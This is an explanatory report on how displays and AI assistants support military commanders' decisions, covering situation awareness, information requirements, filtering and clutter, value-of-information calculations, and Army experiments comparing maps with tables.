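# Displays and interfaces for military commanders assisted by AI

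## What a commander needs from a display and what AI assistants add

Military commanders, the officers who decide what a force does and answer for the result, follow and direct operations through displays of maps, tables, text and graphics. Commanders of all but the smallest units see little of a battle directly, so most of what they know about it comes from a screen or from someone who has looked at one. Over the past decade, armed forces have added AI assistants to these displays, software that filters information, assesses the situation or proposes actions for a human to decide on. What commanders know about a battle, and which options they consider, now depend partly on what this software includes or leaves out.

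### The commander, the staff and the plan

Soldiers call a commander's work command and control. The US Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, use "command" for making decisions and ordering action, and "control" for monitoring and steering what follows. The US Marine Corps doctrine manual *Command and Control* (1996), still in force in a lightly edited 2018 version, emphasizes feedback. It describes control as the flow of information back to the commander about the gap between the goal and the situation. Most of that feedback reaches the commander through the display.

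In an invented example, a battalion of 600 soldiers has orders to cross a river and take a road junction on the far side. There is a bridge, and a ford five kilometres to the south. During the night, several hundred messages reach the staff, the officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and other fields for the commander. Scouts hear engines near the bridge. A drone films four vehicles under trees on the far bank. It has rained upstream, and at three in the morning an engineer at the ford measures 70 centimetres of water, rising by 10 centimetres an hour. The battalion's trucks can wade through up to one metre.

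The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's experience for teaching, expects staff officers to look for such information, each in their own field, and to work out how it affects the plan. The US Marine Corps describes this work as moving through four classes of information. The drone's video signal is raw data, and a still image with a grid reference is processed data. Once an analyst has compared the image with the scouts' report and judged both reliable, the staff has the knowledge that a tank platoon is guarding the bridge. The last class is understanding, which takes judgment, and in this case it means recognizing that the enemy expects the attack at the bridge and is hardly watching the ford.

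The results go onto the common operational picture, a shared map display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain. The map draws on a database of objects, each with a position, an identity and a time of last report. Every headquarters adds to the database and filters it for its own area and role, so a battalion and the brigade above it see the same tank platoon at different scales.

A display can make information look more certain than it is, and better graphics make this worse. People who observe something directly have a feel for how sure they are, but that feel is lost when the observation becomes a crisp symbol on somebody else's screen. The U.S. Marine Corps considered this especially dangerous where "impressively displayed information appears especially reliable". Its manual opens with a story that illustrates the problem. A battalion commander zooms in on his digital map, spots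 a small valley that looks like a perfect line of approach, and radios a platoon to take it. The lieutenant on the ground is standing in front of a wall of thorn bushes that the map does not show.

The staff uses the picture to develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. The battalion at the river has two. It can storm the bridge at first light, against tanks, or one company can create a noisy diversion at the bridge while the rest use the ford, provided the trucks are across before six. The US Army's formal planning process has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, plays each one through against likely enemy reactions, and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the orders. McDowell and colleagues regard this process as too linear and slow for future battlefields. The US Marine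 Corps had already concluded in 1996 that most tactical decisions suit a different method, in which an experienced commander recognises the kind of situation at hand and takes the first workable solution. A display for comparing options needs to show them side by side, but an officer who relies on recognition needs above all a good view of the situation.

### Situation awareness and workload

Displays are usually judged by how much situation awareness they give their users. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A display can present every fact correctly and still get its reader only to the first level. An officer at the river who has read "70 centimetres, rising" has reached that level. The officer reaches the second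 by understanding that the trucks can still cross, and the third by realising that they will not be able to cross after six o'clock. The choice between the two plans depends on that last fact.

Endsley named attention and working memory as critical limits on how much people can take in and interpret. Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. Heavy workload often reduces situation awareness, but awareness can also be poor when workload is light. A commander handling too many radio calls may miss rising water, and a rested commander with little on the screen may also miss it if the display doesn't show the water level.

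More information therefore helps only up to a point. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) bases its case for AI filtering on research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that decision quality rises with the amount of information up to some level and then falls. Finding that level for a tired battalion commander would require experiments.

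The U.S. Marine Corps holds that commanders need three pictures for awareness of a battle: a close-up of what the troops are going through, which they get best by visiting them; the overall pattern of forces; and the battle as the enemy commander sees it. A map display shows the overall pattern well, but it shows the close-up poorly and the enemy commander's view hardly at all, because that view must mostly be inferred.

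### The right information, in the right way, at the right time

Military writers have long summed all this up in a slogan. In *Information Enhancement on Today's Battlefield*, Walsh (1995), a Marine major, described the aim as getting the right information to the right person at the right time. A year later, the U.S. Marine Corps manual repeated this and added that the information should arrive "in the right form" and without overload. The slogan is probably older than either text.

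The goal of getting the right information to the right person is easy to agree with but hard to build into a system. *The Right Information… and Intelligent Nodes*, by Dawidowicz, Jackson and other Army authors (2003), called it "a vague and largely misunderstood requirement". The paper criticized military networks for moving information the way a postal service moves parcels, leaving recipients to work out which parcels mattered. An interface that serves one commander already has its "right person", but three design problems remain.

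Selection means deciding what to show. Of the several hundred messages at the river, perhaps five matter to the choice between bridge and ford, and the water level is one of them only because a plan depends on it. The selection also depends on the commander's rank. Dawidowicz and colleagues observed that a division commander cares about brigades and battalions and does not need the exact movements of a squad.

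Form is the problem of how to show the information. The water level could appear as a number in a table, as a colour on the map, or as a line on a clock face with the words "ford closes 0600". Only the clock face saves the reader from working out when the ford will close. But simplifying can hide detail the commander needs. Dawidowicz and colleagues asked what a commander has learned from a report that one company is "green" and another "amber", when the decision may depend on litres of fuel. The colonel in the Marine Corps story has the opposite complaint. He cuts off a new intelligence officer who is reading out rainfall figures, because he wants to know whether the helicopters can fly and whether his tanks will get stuck.

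Commanders need information at the right time. An alert about rising water at three o'clock leaves time to move the trucks, but the same alert at half past five is useless, and an alert for every centimetre would break the commander's concentration. *Understanding Commanders' Information Needs* (Kahan, Worley and Stasz, 2000) draws on observations of Army command posts in 12 exercises and identifies three modes in which commanders and staffs communicate. In "pipeline" mode, information flows in a set order and format, as at a morning briefing. In "alarm" mode, an exceptional event triggers a message. In "tree" mode, the commander asks a question, and the answer prompts the next. Pipeline mode calls for a standing display, alarm mode for an alert, and tree mode for a means of searching.

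### From paper maps to computers

For much of the twentieth century, soldiers in command posts drew unit symbols in grease pencil on clear plastic laid over a paper map, and listed strength, fuel and ammunition in rows on boards. Computer displays kept both formats. A graphic display shows information by position, shape, size or colour, while a tabular display, or "tote" in older Army usage, arranges letters and numbers in rows and columns. US Army researchers were running experiments on such displays by the 1960s.

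Software that advised on military decisions followed in the 1970s and relied on elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). In the 1990s TRADOC, the US Army's training and doctrine command, made "battlefield visualization" a goal and expected digital systems to give soldiers a common view of what needed doing. But each service bought its own systems, and the Army had separate ones for manoeuvre, intelligence and air defence. As a result, commanders and staffs were still combining enormous amounts of battle information by hand despite the computers, as the 1998 conference paper *Collective asset display for commander's decision making* records.

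As a remedy, Dawidowicz and colleagues proposed in 2003 software assistants that would learn what each officer needed to know, follow the commander's intent, help to develop courses of action and converse in English. They thought a limited version was possible "in a very short time". Conversation became practical only some twenty years later, with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), an article by Army Research Laboratory scientists and others, shows that the pieces were still spread across separate systems. Nett Warrior gave foot soldiers a digital map of nearby forces but did not use AI. The Automated Planning Framework could help to write a plan and compare it with actual progress, but it lacked advanced graphics.

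### What AI assistants do in 2026

The assistants now in service or on offer do four main jobs. The most basic is fusing reports, or combining signals about the same thing from different sources into one entry on the picture. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, which takes in data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. At the river, fusion would combine the engine noise and the drone film into one entry for a single tank platoon. If the noise and the film came from two different platoons, the picture would leave one out.

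Image-recognition models also search video and satellite pictures and flag vehicles, buildings or changes in the terrain. The operator, meaning anyone who works through the interface, can set rules for when the system sends a notification. MetaConstellation also answers questions in plain language, such as which crossing will carry a loaded truck at six. Much of this description comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues caution that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing.

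Drafting plans is the most ambitious job for an AI assistant. Decision support software can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and language models can write the accompanying briefing. The US Air Force has tested such tools in a series of trials called DASH. In 2024, McDowell and colleagues envisioned a future in which a planner sketches on a board, or highlights part of a plan and says "fix that", and the software immediately redraws the plan and reports the new risks.

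How far a commander should trust an AI assistant depends on the task. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sorted proposed military uses into awareness, planning and prediction, and urged extra scrutiny for prediction unless it rests on well-understood physics. Researchers have properly validated few models of combat beyond the physical ones. An enemy's next move, like an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors, also remains partly uncertain no matter how much data the software has. AI models have become far more capable since 2024, but this particular objection applies regardless of their capability.

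In the US forces the most prominent system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps expanded its licence on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and every command in the service can now use the system (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

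The published evidence for Maven is mostly about speed. Matei and Reed write that turning satellite images into strike recommendations once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute, though later in the article they say "mere minutes". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of one about every four minutes. These figures don't measure how well the officers who approved the strikes understood what was on their screens.

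The US Army is building a second system, Next Generation Command and Control, in which applications for all its branches use one shared store of data. In October 2026 it awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to write those applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The Army's intelligence staffs also share an analysis tool, the Army Intelligence Data Platform.

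Ukraine's DELTA has had the most demanding use. It began as a digital map and grew into a set of online services for the whole Ukrainian military, including Avengers, which detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and Vezha, which analysts use to work on drone footage. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA exchanged data with 15 command systems from 10 countries. Matei and Reed open their article with a scene from the front near Bakhmut, in which an intelligence captain looks at an uncluttered display of enemy markers, each with a threat level and a confidence score. An alert about a suspected armoured column three kilometres to the north concerns him, and he requests a strike without looking at the full video or the underlying reports. Matei and Reed present the scene as a model of good practice, which it may well be if the software has picked the right alert.

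## Choosing which information to show

Selection begins during planning, when commanders list the questions they need answered to make decisions. US forces call these questions critical information requirements. As reports arrive, the staff, increasingly with the help of software, matches them to the list, combines details into totals for each unit, and shows only what the current task needs. The rest stays in the system, where the commander can call it up.

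### The commander's questions

A critical information requirement is a gap in the commander's knowledge that affects a decision. US doctrine divides these gaps into priority intelligence requirements, which concern the enemy and the environment, and friendly force information requirements, which concern the commander's own troops and equipment (NDU Press, 2024). The battalion at the river might have three requirements: until what hour loaded trucks can use the ford, whether the tanks at the bridge have moved, and how many trucks will be ready by four o'clock.

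Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide based on observing joint headquarters, reports that the intelligence staff usually drafts the questions about the enemy and the planners draft those about friendly forces. The commander approves the list, and the staff ties the questions to the decisions they serve. One chart in the guide presents a decision as a set of conditions and marks each as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed. If all the conditions hold, the commander considers the action. For the battalion, the conditions for using the ford would be that the water stays below one metre until six and that the tanks stay at the bridge. The "not assessed" mark is useful because a blank space could mean either that the tanks are still there or that nobody has looked.

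The guide also warns senior headquarters against tying the whole list to decisions that planners can foresee, because this can leave too little support for the slower work of judging whether a campaign is succeeding. Senior commanders who keep asking about decisions they have delegated also force their subordinates to stop and write extra reports. Some events, such as an aircraft crash or a command post being out of contact for more than two hours, may justify waking the commander without requiring a decision. Joint Staff J7 would keep these events on a separate list because they tend to draw senior commanders into tactical detail.

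Lists also go out of date, and a filter that works from an old list will show commanders information they no longer need. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* describes a division that assessed its operation every day of an exercise but never deliberately went back to the assumptions in its plan. Halfway through, its leaders ordered the staff to rework the friendly force requirements, and the staff struggled at first to find a way to do it. This division was probably not unusual, since the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO*, which draws on several large exercises, concludes that staff processes often fail to meet the information requirements behind the commander's decisions.

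### Matching and combining reports

Matching a report to a question is easy when they share a subject, as with the engineer's measurement at the ford and the question about the trucks. A filter that looks for places or key words would drop a message that it has rained upstream, because the message mentions neither the ford nor the trucks. The message is relevant because rain upstream raises the water at the ford some hours later, but someone has to know this, or the software needs a model of the river.

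Several reports may also describe the same thing. In the 1990s the US Army's All Source Analysis System collected sightings of enemy vehicles from platoons across a whole task force, but the intelligence officer still had to merge the duplicates by hand. Lickteig, Sterling and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing Battle Command Information Requirements and the Military Decision Making Process*, gave this as one reason for trying out better displays. In December 1997, 20 soldiers at Fort Knox acted as a battalion task force and its staff in three simulated missions, using equipment meant to resemble that of 2010 to 2015. Afterwards they and a group of observers filled in questionnaires. The displays had generally "met or nearly met" the soldiers' information requirements, and no type of information came close to being rated "exceeded". Lickteig and colleagues called these results exploratory.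 The soldiers were also rating their own needs, and people may not notice that something is missing if they never thought to ask for it.

Once the duplicates are gone, the staff or the software combines the details by unit, so a brigade commander sees one fuel figure for a battalion instead of one for each vehicle. But averages can mislead. If three equally equipped companies have 90, 90 and 30 per cent of their fuel, the battalion average is 70 per cent, which seems adequate. If the company with 30 per cent has to make the long detour by the ford, however, the display should show the lowest figure.

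### When a report is worth showing

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, information is worth showing if it could change the choice. Suppose a commander can take route A, over a bridge, or route B, which avoids the bridge. On a scale from 0 to 100, route A is worth 100 if the bridge is standing and 20 if it is not. Route B is worth 60 either way. The commander estimates a 0.7 probability that the bridge is standing.

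Without any report, route A is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 on average. This is more than route B's 60, so the commander takes route A. With a perfectly reliable report, the commander takes route A when the bridge is standing and route B when it is down, for an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88. The report is therefore worth 88 − 76 = 12.

If waiting for the report would take 15 points off either route, the commander should set off without it. The report would be worth nothing if route B scored only 15, because route A would then be better even with the bridge down. It would be worth the most, 20 points, if the bridge had an even chance of standing, because the two routes would then be equally good.

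A report's value falls quickly as the scout becomes less reliable. If the scout is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the bridge is standing, the report is worth only 4 points. At 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because even if the scout reports that the bridge is down, the chance that it is standing falls only to one half, and route A is still as good as route B.

A display raises a slightly different question, because the computer already has the report and only has to decide whether to show it. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) defines the expected value of revealed information to answer it. The software works out the best action given what is on the screen, and then the best action with one more item added. It scores both actions using all the information it has, and the difference is the value of showing the item. If the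 report confirms that the bridge is standing, the commander takes route A either way, so showing it is worth 0. If the report is that the bridge is down, showing it raises the outcome from 20 to 60, a gain of 40. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, these values average the same 12 points.

Horvitz and Barry then accounted for the time it takes to read an item, since delay can make every outcome worse. They also proposed a version that replaces the ideal decision maker with a model of what the actual user will believe and do. A tired officer, for example, may overlook or misread a report that would have changed the ideal decision maker's choice.

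The test can value information only against the options someone has listed, so a report of a second, unguarded bridge scores zero if no plan uses that bridge. Software that tests reports one at a time can also discard reports that are useful only in combination. In the example, one scout who is right 70 per cent of the time was worth nothing, but two such scouts who make their errors independently are together worth about 3.4 points, because the commander should switch to route B if both report the bridge down. Staffs rarely have such tidy numbers, so the calculation is probably most useful as a habit of asking which decision each item on a screen could change.

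### What officers look up

Designers can also watch what information officers consult when they are free to choose. The most detailed study of this kind in this report is *Effects of Expertise and Cognitive Style on Information Use in Tactical Decision Making* (Michel and Riedel, 1988). Officers at Fort Leavenworth played a division's operations planner and had up to four hours to recommend a plan, once for an attack and once for a defence. They could request any report in a database, and a computer recorded every request. Sixteen officers took part, but computer problems spoiled the first eight officers' sessions. The results come from two sessions with each of the other eight, four majors studying at the staff college and four lieutenant colonels who taught there.

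The officers opened between 17 and 68 text items per session, counting repeat views, with an average of about 42. Of the 114 database items common to both scenarios, only two were opened in all 16 sessions: the corps mission statement and the division commander's guidance. Nobody opened 27 of the items, most of which were detailed figures on losses, prisoners, fuel and ammunition for parts of the division.

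Students averaged 53 views and instructors 32, and the instructors relied more on summaries. All the students checked fuel and ammunition in both sessions, while no instructor did so in either. The scenarios had no supply problems, so the instructors lost nothing by skipping these checks. Both groups preferred conclusions to raw figures. Over all the sessions, summary items averaged 10.3 views each, items with division-wide totals 5.6, and detailed items 2.2.

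Despite these differences, the officers arrived at much the same plans. The database may have been redundant, so that officers who read summaries and those who read battalion figures could reach the same conclusion. The problems may also have been too easy for a poor selection of information to lead to a worse plan, and Michel and Riedel wanted more complex scenarios for later work. They had no numerical score for the quality of the plans. Although their results are good evidence that officers' habits vary, they are weak evidence that the choice of information makes no difference.

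They concluded that designers should not build a decision aid around a single expert, and that an aid for division commanders should draw on people who have commanded divisions. They were more cautious about adapting displays to each user. An officer may prefer certain information but perform just as well without it, so they wanted proof that a preference affects performance before anyone designed for it.

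### Removing clutter

In *Visual Displays for the Modern Army*, a review of US Army research, Regal and Knapp (1985) defined clutter as more information than the user can efficiently process and use. By this definition, a map can be cluttered even if every symbol on it is important, because an officer who wants to count the artillery units has to search through all the infantry and armour to find them.

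One remedy is to remove detail from the map permanently. Granda (1976) tested whether this harms decisions in *A Comparison Between a Standard Map and a Reduced Detail Map*. The reduced map kept the tops and bottoms of hills, the steepest slopes, wider bodies of water, primary and secondary roads, major areas of vegetation and major towns. In a simulation, majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels planned an attack and then fought one following a plan the researchers supplied. Each officer used either the standard map or the reduced one, and all could search a computer database covering intelligence, supply, engineering and other subjects.

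The planning results cover 27 officers, and the combat results cover 20. Map detail made no significant difference to any of the 11 measures of how officers gathered information, or to the three combat scores. Six of the 15 officers with the reduced map called their map inadequate, while none of the 12 with the standard map did. But officers who disliked the reduced map did not score significantly worse in the combat phase than those who accepted it.

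The missing detail may still have been useful. With ten officers on each map in the combat phase, the experiment would usually detect only a very large difference, of around 1.3 standard deviations or more. Granda asked for further tests with several scenarios and carefully chosen, sensitive measures. The database may also have made up for some of what the map lacked. Officers with the reduced map seemed to start opening data earlier, possibly to find what they would normally have read off the map.

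Officers tend to ask for more information. Regal and Knapp cite surveys in which users wanted more on their displays, even though experiments suggested that they could manage with less. Both findings may be right, because a one-day experiment includes few surprises, and an officer who asks to see farm tracks may be thinking of the one operation in twenty where a track decides the outcome.

### Fixed, user-set and task-based filters

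The reduced map is a fixed filter, meaning that a designer decides once what everyone will see. It is predictable because its users can learn exactly what it leaves out. But it leaves out the same things on every mission, including missions the designer did not foresee. A designer can fix this by keeping the full map one click away, but that works only if the officer has some reason to suspect that a track is missing.

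A user-set filter lets operators choose what to show. They might hide the infantry and armour while studying the artillery, for example, and then bring them back. In a series of experiments, Regal and Knapp found that people solved problems significantly faster and more accurately when they could remove irrelevant information, across different tasks and levels of clutter. But users have to know what is relevant, and setting the filter takes effort they may not be able to spare. They can also forget that they have hidden something. A line on the screen reading "42 units hidden", with a button to restore the units, would remind them, but it would not help an operator who never realised that the infantry mattered.

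A filter that infers needs from the task updates what it shows as the situation changes. NASA used one called Vista, whose design Horvitz and Barry describe, to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. Vista estimated the probability of each fault from live sensor data, allowing for possible sensor failures. When its estimates indicated a possible problem in one engine, it expanded that engine's panel from a short summary into a full presentation. The panels stayed in the same arrangement so engineers knew where to look, and engineers could still open anything in the system by hand. A version of Vista entered service at Mission Control in 1993, and its designers reported that the combination worked well.

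*Application of Cognitive Modeling to Tactical Scene Generation* (Sheffer and Vaughan, 1999) describes a similar assistant for submarine crews, designed to work from plans that experts had written in advance. When an operator acknowledged a collision warning, the software selected the other vessel, zoomed the map to show both vessels, drew the uncertainty in the other vessel's position, and displayed the matching sonar data. It then waited for the operator before taking further steps, so that the display didn't change too fast to follow. Operators could edit the plans or write their own. They could also choose whether to rank the vessels on the main list by an algorithm or by their own scheme, so the design is partly task-based and partly set by the user.

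Filters of this kind fail when the software misjudges the task or its importance, and a later section covers the harm done when an AI filter hides something that matters. One safeguard is to fade items instead of deleting them. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users defend against aircraft in a simulation while an algorithm continuously rated each aircraft's threat. The software dimmed the symbols of the less threatening aircraft, according to a 2004 conference paper on the work. A dimmed aircraft stays on the screen, so an operator who disagrees with its rating can still see it and check.

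The Fort Leavenworth results suggest that such software should rely more on the stage of planning than on an officer's past choices. An officer's choices in one session did not clearly predict their choices in the next, so an assistant that learned personal habits would have had little basis for its predictions. The order of work was more regular. Officers typically began with the mission and their own forces, turned to the terrain and the enemy, went through personnel and supply, and then returned to operations or intelligence to confirm what mattered to their plan. Software that recognised the stage of planning could have guessed the next subject fairly well, though not the exact report.

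### Getting to the detail underneath

All these filters are safer when the commander can open a summary and see the details behind it. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. McDermott and Folds (2022), in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems*, compare it to following a baseball game through the final score, the highlights, or a record of every pitch. They argue that military systems should keep several levels of detail available at every level of command, because information otherwise gets lost or wrongly simplified on its way down, and people fill the gaps by guessing. They also acknowledge that more research is needed on how well progressive disclosure works for teams of humans and machines.

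The top layer can be very brief. Air Force space leaders complained that command systems mostly served analysts and did not combine information into a form leaders could act on. In *Headline-based Human-Computer Interface to Aggregate Space Indications and Warnings*, Ianni, Sheaff and colleagues responded by exploring an interface built around headlines, like the front page of a newspaper. The submarine assistant, by contrast, let operators trace a vessel's estimated position and identity back through each stage of processing to the raw sensor data.

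Access to the detail behind a summary makes up for a bad selection only if someone looks at it, and the officers at Fort Leavenworth seldom checked the figures. A summary should therefore indicate what it is based on, such as the number and age of the reports. At the river, the line "ford closes 0600" might have "1 report, 0300" beside it in small type. A commander who opens it at 0430 finds a single measurement, 90 minutes old, and a forecast that assumes the water has kept rising at the same rate. The commander can then send the engineer back to measure again before the trucks move.

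## Maps and graphics compared with text and tables

US Army researchers began comparing maps with tables in the 1960s and repeatedly found no difference in how well people made decisions. Two later experiments, one American and one Canadian, found clear advantages for maps and for pictures placed beside the text. Differences in the tasks people were given explain part of this conflict, and the small size of one early experiment explains some of the rest.

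### The same companies in three forms

Suppose the battalion at the river has three companies on the near bank. In text, the situation might read as follows. A Company is at 4 kilometres east and 5 north on the map grid and has 80 per cent of its fuel. B Company is at 7 east and 7 north, with 65 per cent. C Company is at 5 east and 2 north, with 40 per cent. The ford is at 8 east and 3 north.

As a table, it looks like this:

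| | East (km) | North (km) | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Company | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| B Company | 7 | 7 | 65% |
| C Company | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Ford | 8 | 3 | |

And as a map, with the river on the right, the bridge marked "=" and the ford marked "F":

```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  =
7   .  .  .  .  .  .  B  ~
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  ~
5   .  .  .  A  .  .  .  ~
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  ~
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  F
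2   .  .  .  .  C  .  .  ~
1   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  ~
    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

Asked which company is nearest the ford, most people will pick C after a glance at the map. With the table, they have to subtract the coordinates, square the differences, add them and take the root for each company. The distances are 4.5 kilometres for A, 4.1 for B and 3.2 for C. Someone in a hurry might look only at the first column and pick B, because its 7 is closest to the ford's 8.

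An officer who asks how much fuel B Company has left can find the answer in the table, where the row for B meets the column for fuel. The map does not show it. A designer could print the fuel figure beside each symbol, but on a map of sixty units the officer would first have to find B, which is easier in an alphabetical list. The text is adequate for three companies, but with sixty it would be the worst of the three formats for either question, since the officer would have to read from the top to find the right unit.

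### Equal information, unequal effort

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguished the information in a display from the effort of using it. They built models of a problem solver that worked either from sentences or from a diagram with the same content. Simon had already defined two kinds of equivalence between displays, which Davies (2001) summarises. Two displays are informationally equivalent if people can infer from either one everything that is in the other. They are computationally equivalent if every inference is also as quick and easy with one as with the other. Adding fuel figures to the map above makes it informationally equivalent to the table, but not computationally equivalent, because answering the question about the ford takes a glance at the map and a page of arithmetic with the table.

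The idea comes from computing, where a programmer can store the same data in several ways, each better for some operations than others. According to *Informational equivalence but computational differences* (Waszek, 2022), Simon developed the idea in the 1970s to settle a dispute among psychologists over whether the mind contains anything like images.

The difference in effort has two main causes. Sentences come in a sequence, so two facts that belong together may be far apart, while a diagram can put them in the same place or next to each other. A diagram also shows some relations that people would have to compute from the sentences, such as the distance from C Company to the ford. But Larkin and Simon warned that a diagram does not automatically group the right things, and that the inferences it makes easy may be useless for the problem. For example, the map above makes it easy to see that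 A, B and C form a rough triangle, but that fact is not useful.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens turned the point about grouping into a design rule, the proximity compatibility principle. According to Wickens and Carswell's *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (1995), information that serves a common task or mental operation should be close together in perceptual space. A commander who wants to know which company can make the detour to the ford needs position and fuel at once, so the fuel figure should be beside the symbol on the map. An officer allocating fuel trucks has to compare the three fuel figures with each other, which is easiest in a column. Colour can also tie items together. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (1989), which Wickens wrote with a colleague, examined the effects of both space and colour on displays of aircraft stall conditions.

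In 1991 Iris Vessey, a researcher in business information systems, proposed a broader rule to explain why experiments on graphs and tables in business had given inconsistent results. Vessey attributed the inconsistency to cognitive fit, the match between the form of a display and the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, which involve relations and patterns, and tables suit symbolic tasks, which involve exact values. When form and task match, Vessey wrote, "there will be no need to transform the mental representation" (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). Otherwise, people must convert the information in their heads into a form that suits the task, which takes time and can cause mistakes.

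Vessey and Galletta (1991) tested the theory in *Cognitive Fit* with a year of deposits and withdrawals, which *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces as a graph and as a table. Each participant worked on either a spatial or a textual task, with either a graph or a table. Vessey and Galletta concluded that designers should find out what problems people need to solve and match the display to those problems. They thought giving managers the format they like would make little difference to how well or how fast they solve problems. Michel and Riedel had been similarly wary of adapting displays to officers' preferences.

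### Army experiments that found no difference

In the 1960s the US Army was trying out a computer system for command posts in Germany. Its main output device was a teletypewriter, which mostly printed letters and numbers, so it suited tables better than maps. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) explained in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that if officers did much worse without map symbols, soldiers would have to keep drawing the symbols by hand, or the Army would have to wait for computers that could draw them reliably at an acceptable cost. If officers did equally well with tables, the computer could store and update unit positions straight away.

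Vicino and Ringel (1966), in *Decision making with updated graphic vs. alpha-numeric information*, asked people to decide in which of three sectors an enemy was building up for an attack. Participants watched a series of displays in which the composition and position of the enemy units changed each time, and used their knowledge of enemy attack formations to judge the threat. Some displays used map symbols and others used tables. According to a summary by Ringel and colleagues, the format did not affect the accuracy of the decisions, the amount of information people took in, or their confidence. In 1968 their colleague Green repeated the comparison with a limit of 20 seconds per slide, had each person alternate between the two formats, and also found no difference.

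In *Alpha-Numeric Versus Graphic Displays in a Problem-Solving Task*, Nawrocki (1972) suspected that memory might matter, since psychologists had proposed that people remember words and images differently. He gave 80 enlisted men a chart of 80 military units divided among three task forces and a second chart of how a commander wanted them divided. The men had to write orders to turn the first arrangement into the second, for example by moving one infantry battalion from force A to force C. Half the men saw three-letter abbreviations such as INF and ARM, and the other half saw standard military symbols. Within each half, 20 men could look at both charts throughout. The other 20 studied the first chart for up to ten minutes, gave it back, and worked from memory. The problems had four levels of complexity, from 4 possible types of unit to 32.

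Working from memory was much harder, and more types of unit made it harder still. Using abbreviations instead of symbols had no significant effect on the percentage of correct answers or the time taken. But when the men could see both charts, those with abbreviations made fewer errors of omission, in which they failed to move a type of unit at all. This difference disappeared when they worked from memory.

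The finding about omissions is limited because Nawrocki measured them as a percentage of each man's errors. A smaller share of omissions therefore meant a larger share of other errors, such as moving the wrong number of units or sending them to the wrong force. Total accuracy did not differ significantly. With the abbreviations, the men seem to have made one kind of mistake in place of another, which matters if forgetting a unit is worse than misdirecting it.

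The graphic display also had little chance to help in this experiment. The position of a symbol showed only which of the three forces a unit belonged to, and the table of abbreviations showed that equally well. The display included no terrain or distances, so Nawrocki was in effect comparing two sets of codes for units, and he acknowledged that the task required no spatial reasoning. In his review of earlier work, he notes that Howell and Tate found in 1966, in an experiment on memory for spatial information, that people recalled material better from graphic displays.

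### What the 1973 experiment could detect

A year later Nawrocki ran a more realistic test with 28 field-grade officers (roughly majors to colonels), reported in *Graphic Versus Tote Display of Information in a Simulated Tactical Operations System* (Nawrocki, 1973). In a session of three to four hours, each acted as the operations officer of an American mechanised division defending in Europe, distributing its combat power, organising its units and giving them missions. Fourteen officers received the main information as graphic slides. The other 14 received the same facts as tables, projected in the same way so that only the form would differ. Markers scored the plans out of 78 using a method from the Army's staff college.

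The officers with graphics averaged 32.6 points and took 166 minutes. Those with tables averaged 29.9 points and took 179 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Nawrocki advised the Army to use the cheaper tables wherever it could, at least for now.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that graphics and tables work equally well. The graphics group scored 2.7 points higher, with a standard error of 3.45, which measures how much such a difference would vary from one sample of officers to the next. The 95 per cent interval for the true difference therefore runs from roughly −4 to +10 points. The data are as compatible with tables being 4 points better as with graphics being 10 points better, an improvement of about a third on the table group's score. For time, the interval runs from graphics being 16 minutes slower to their being 41 minutes faster.

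With 14 officers in each group, the experiment would usually have missed any true advantage smaller than about 10 points. To detect a true difference of 2.7 points reliably, Nawrocki would have needed about 180 officers per group. He urged caution because of the small sample, but he also counted the earlier experiments as support. Several results of "no difference" can support one another if each is precise, but they do so much less if each experiment could have missed a large effect, unless someone pools the actual numbers.

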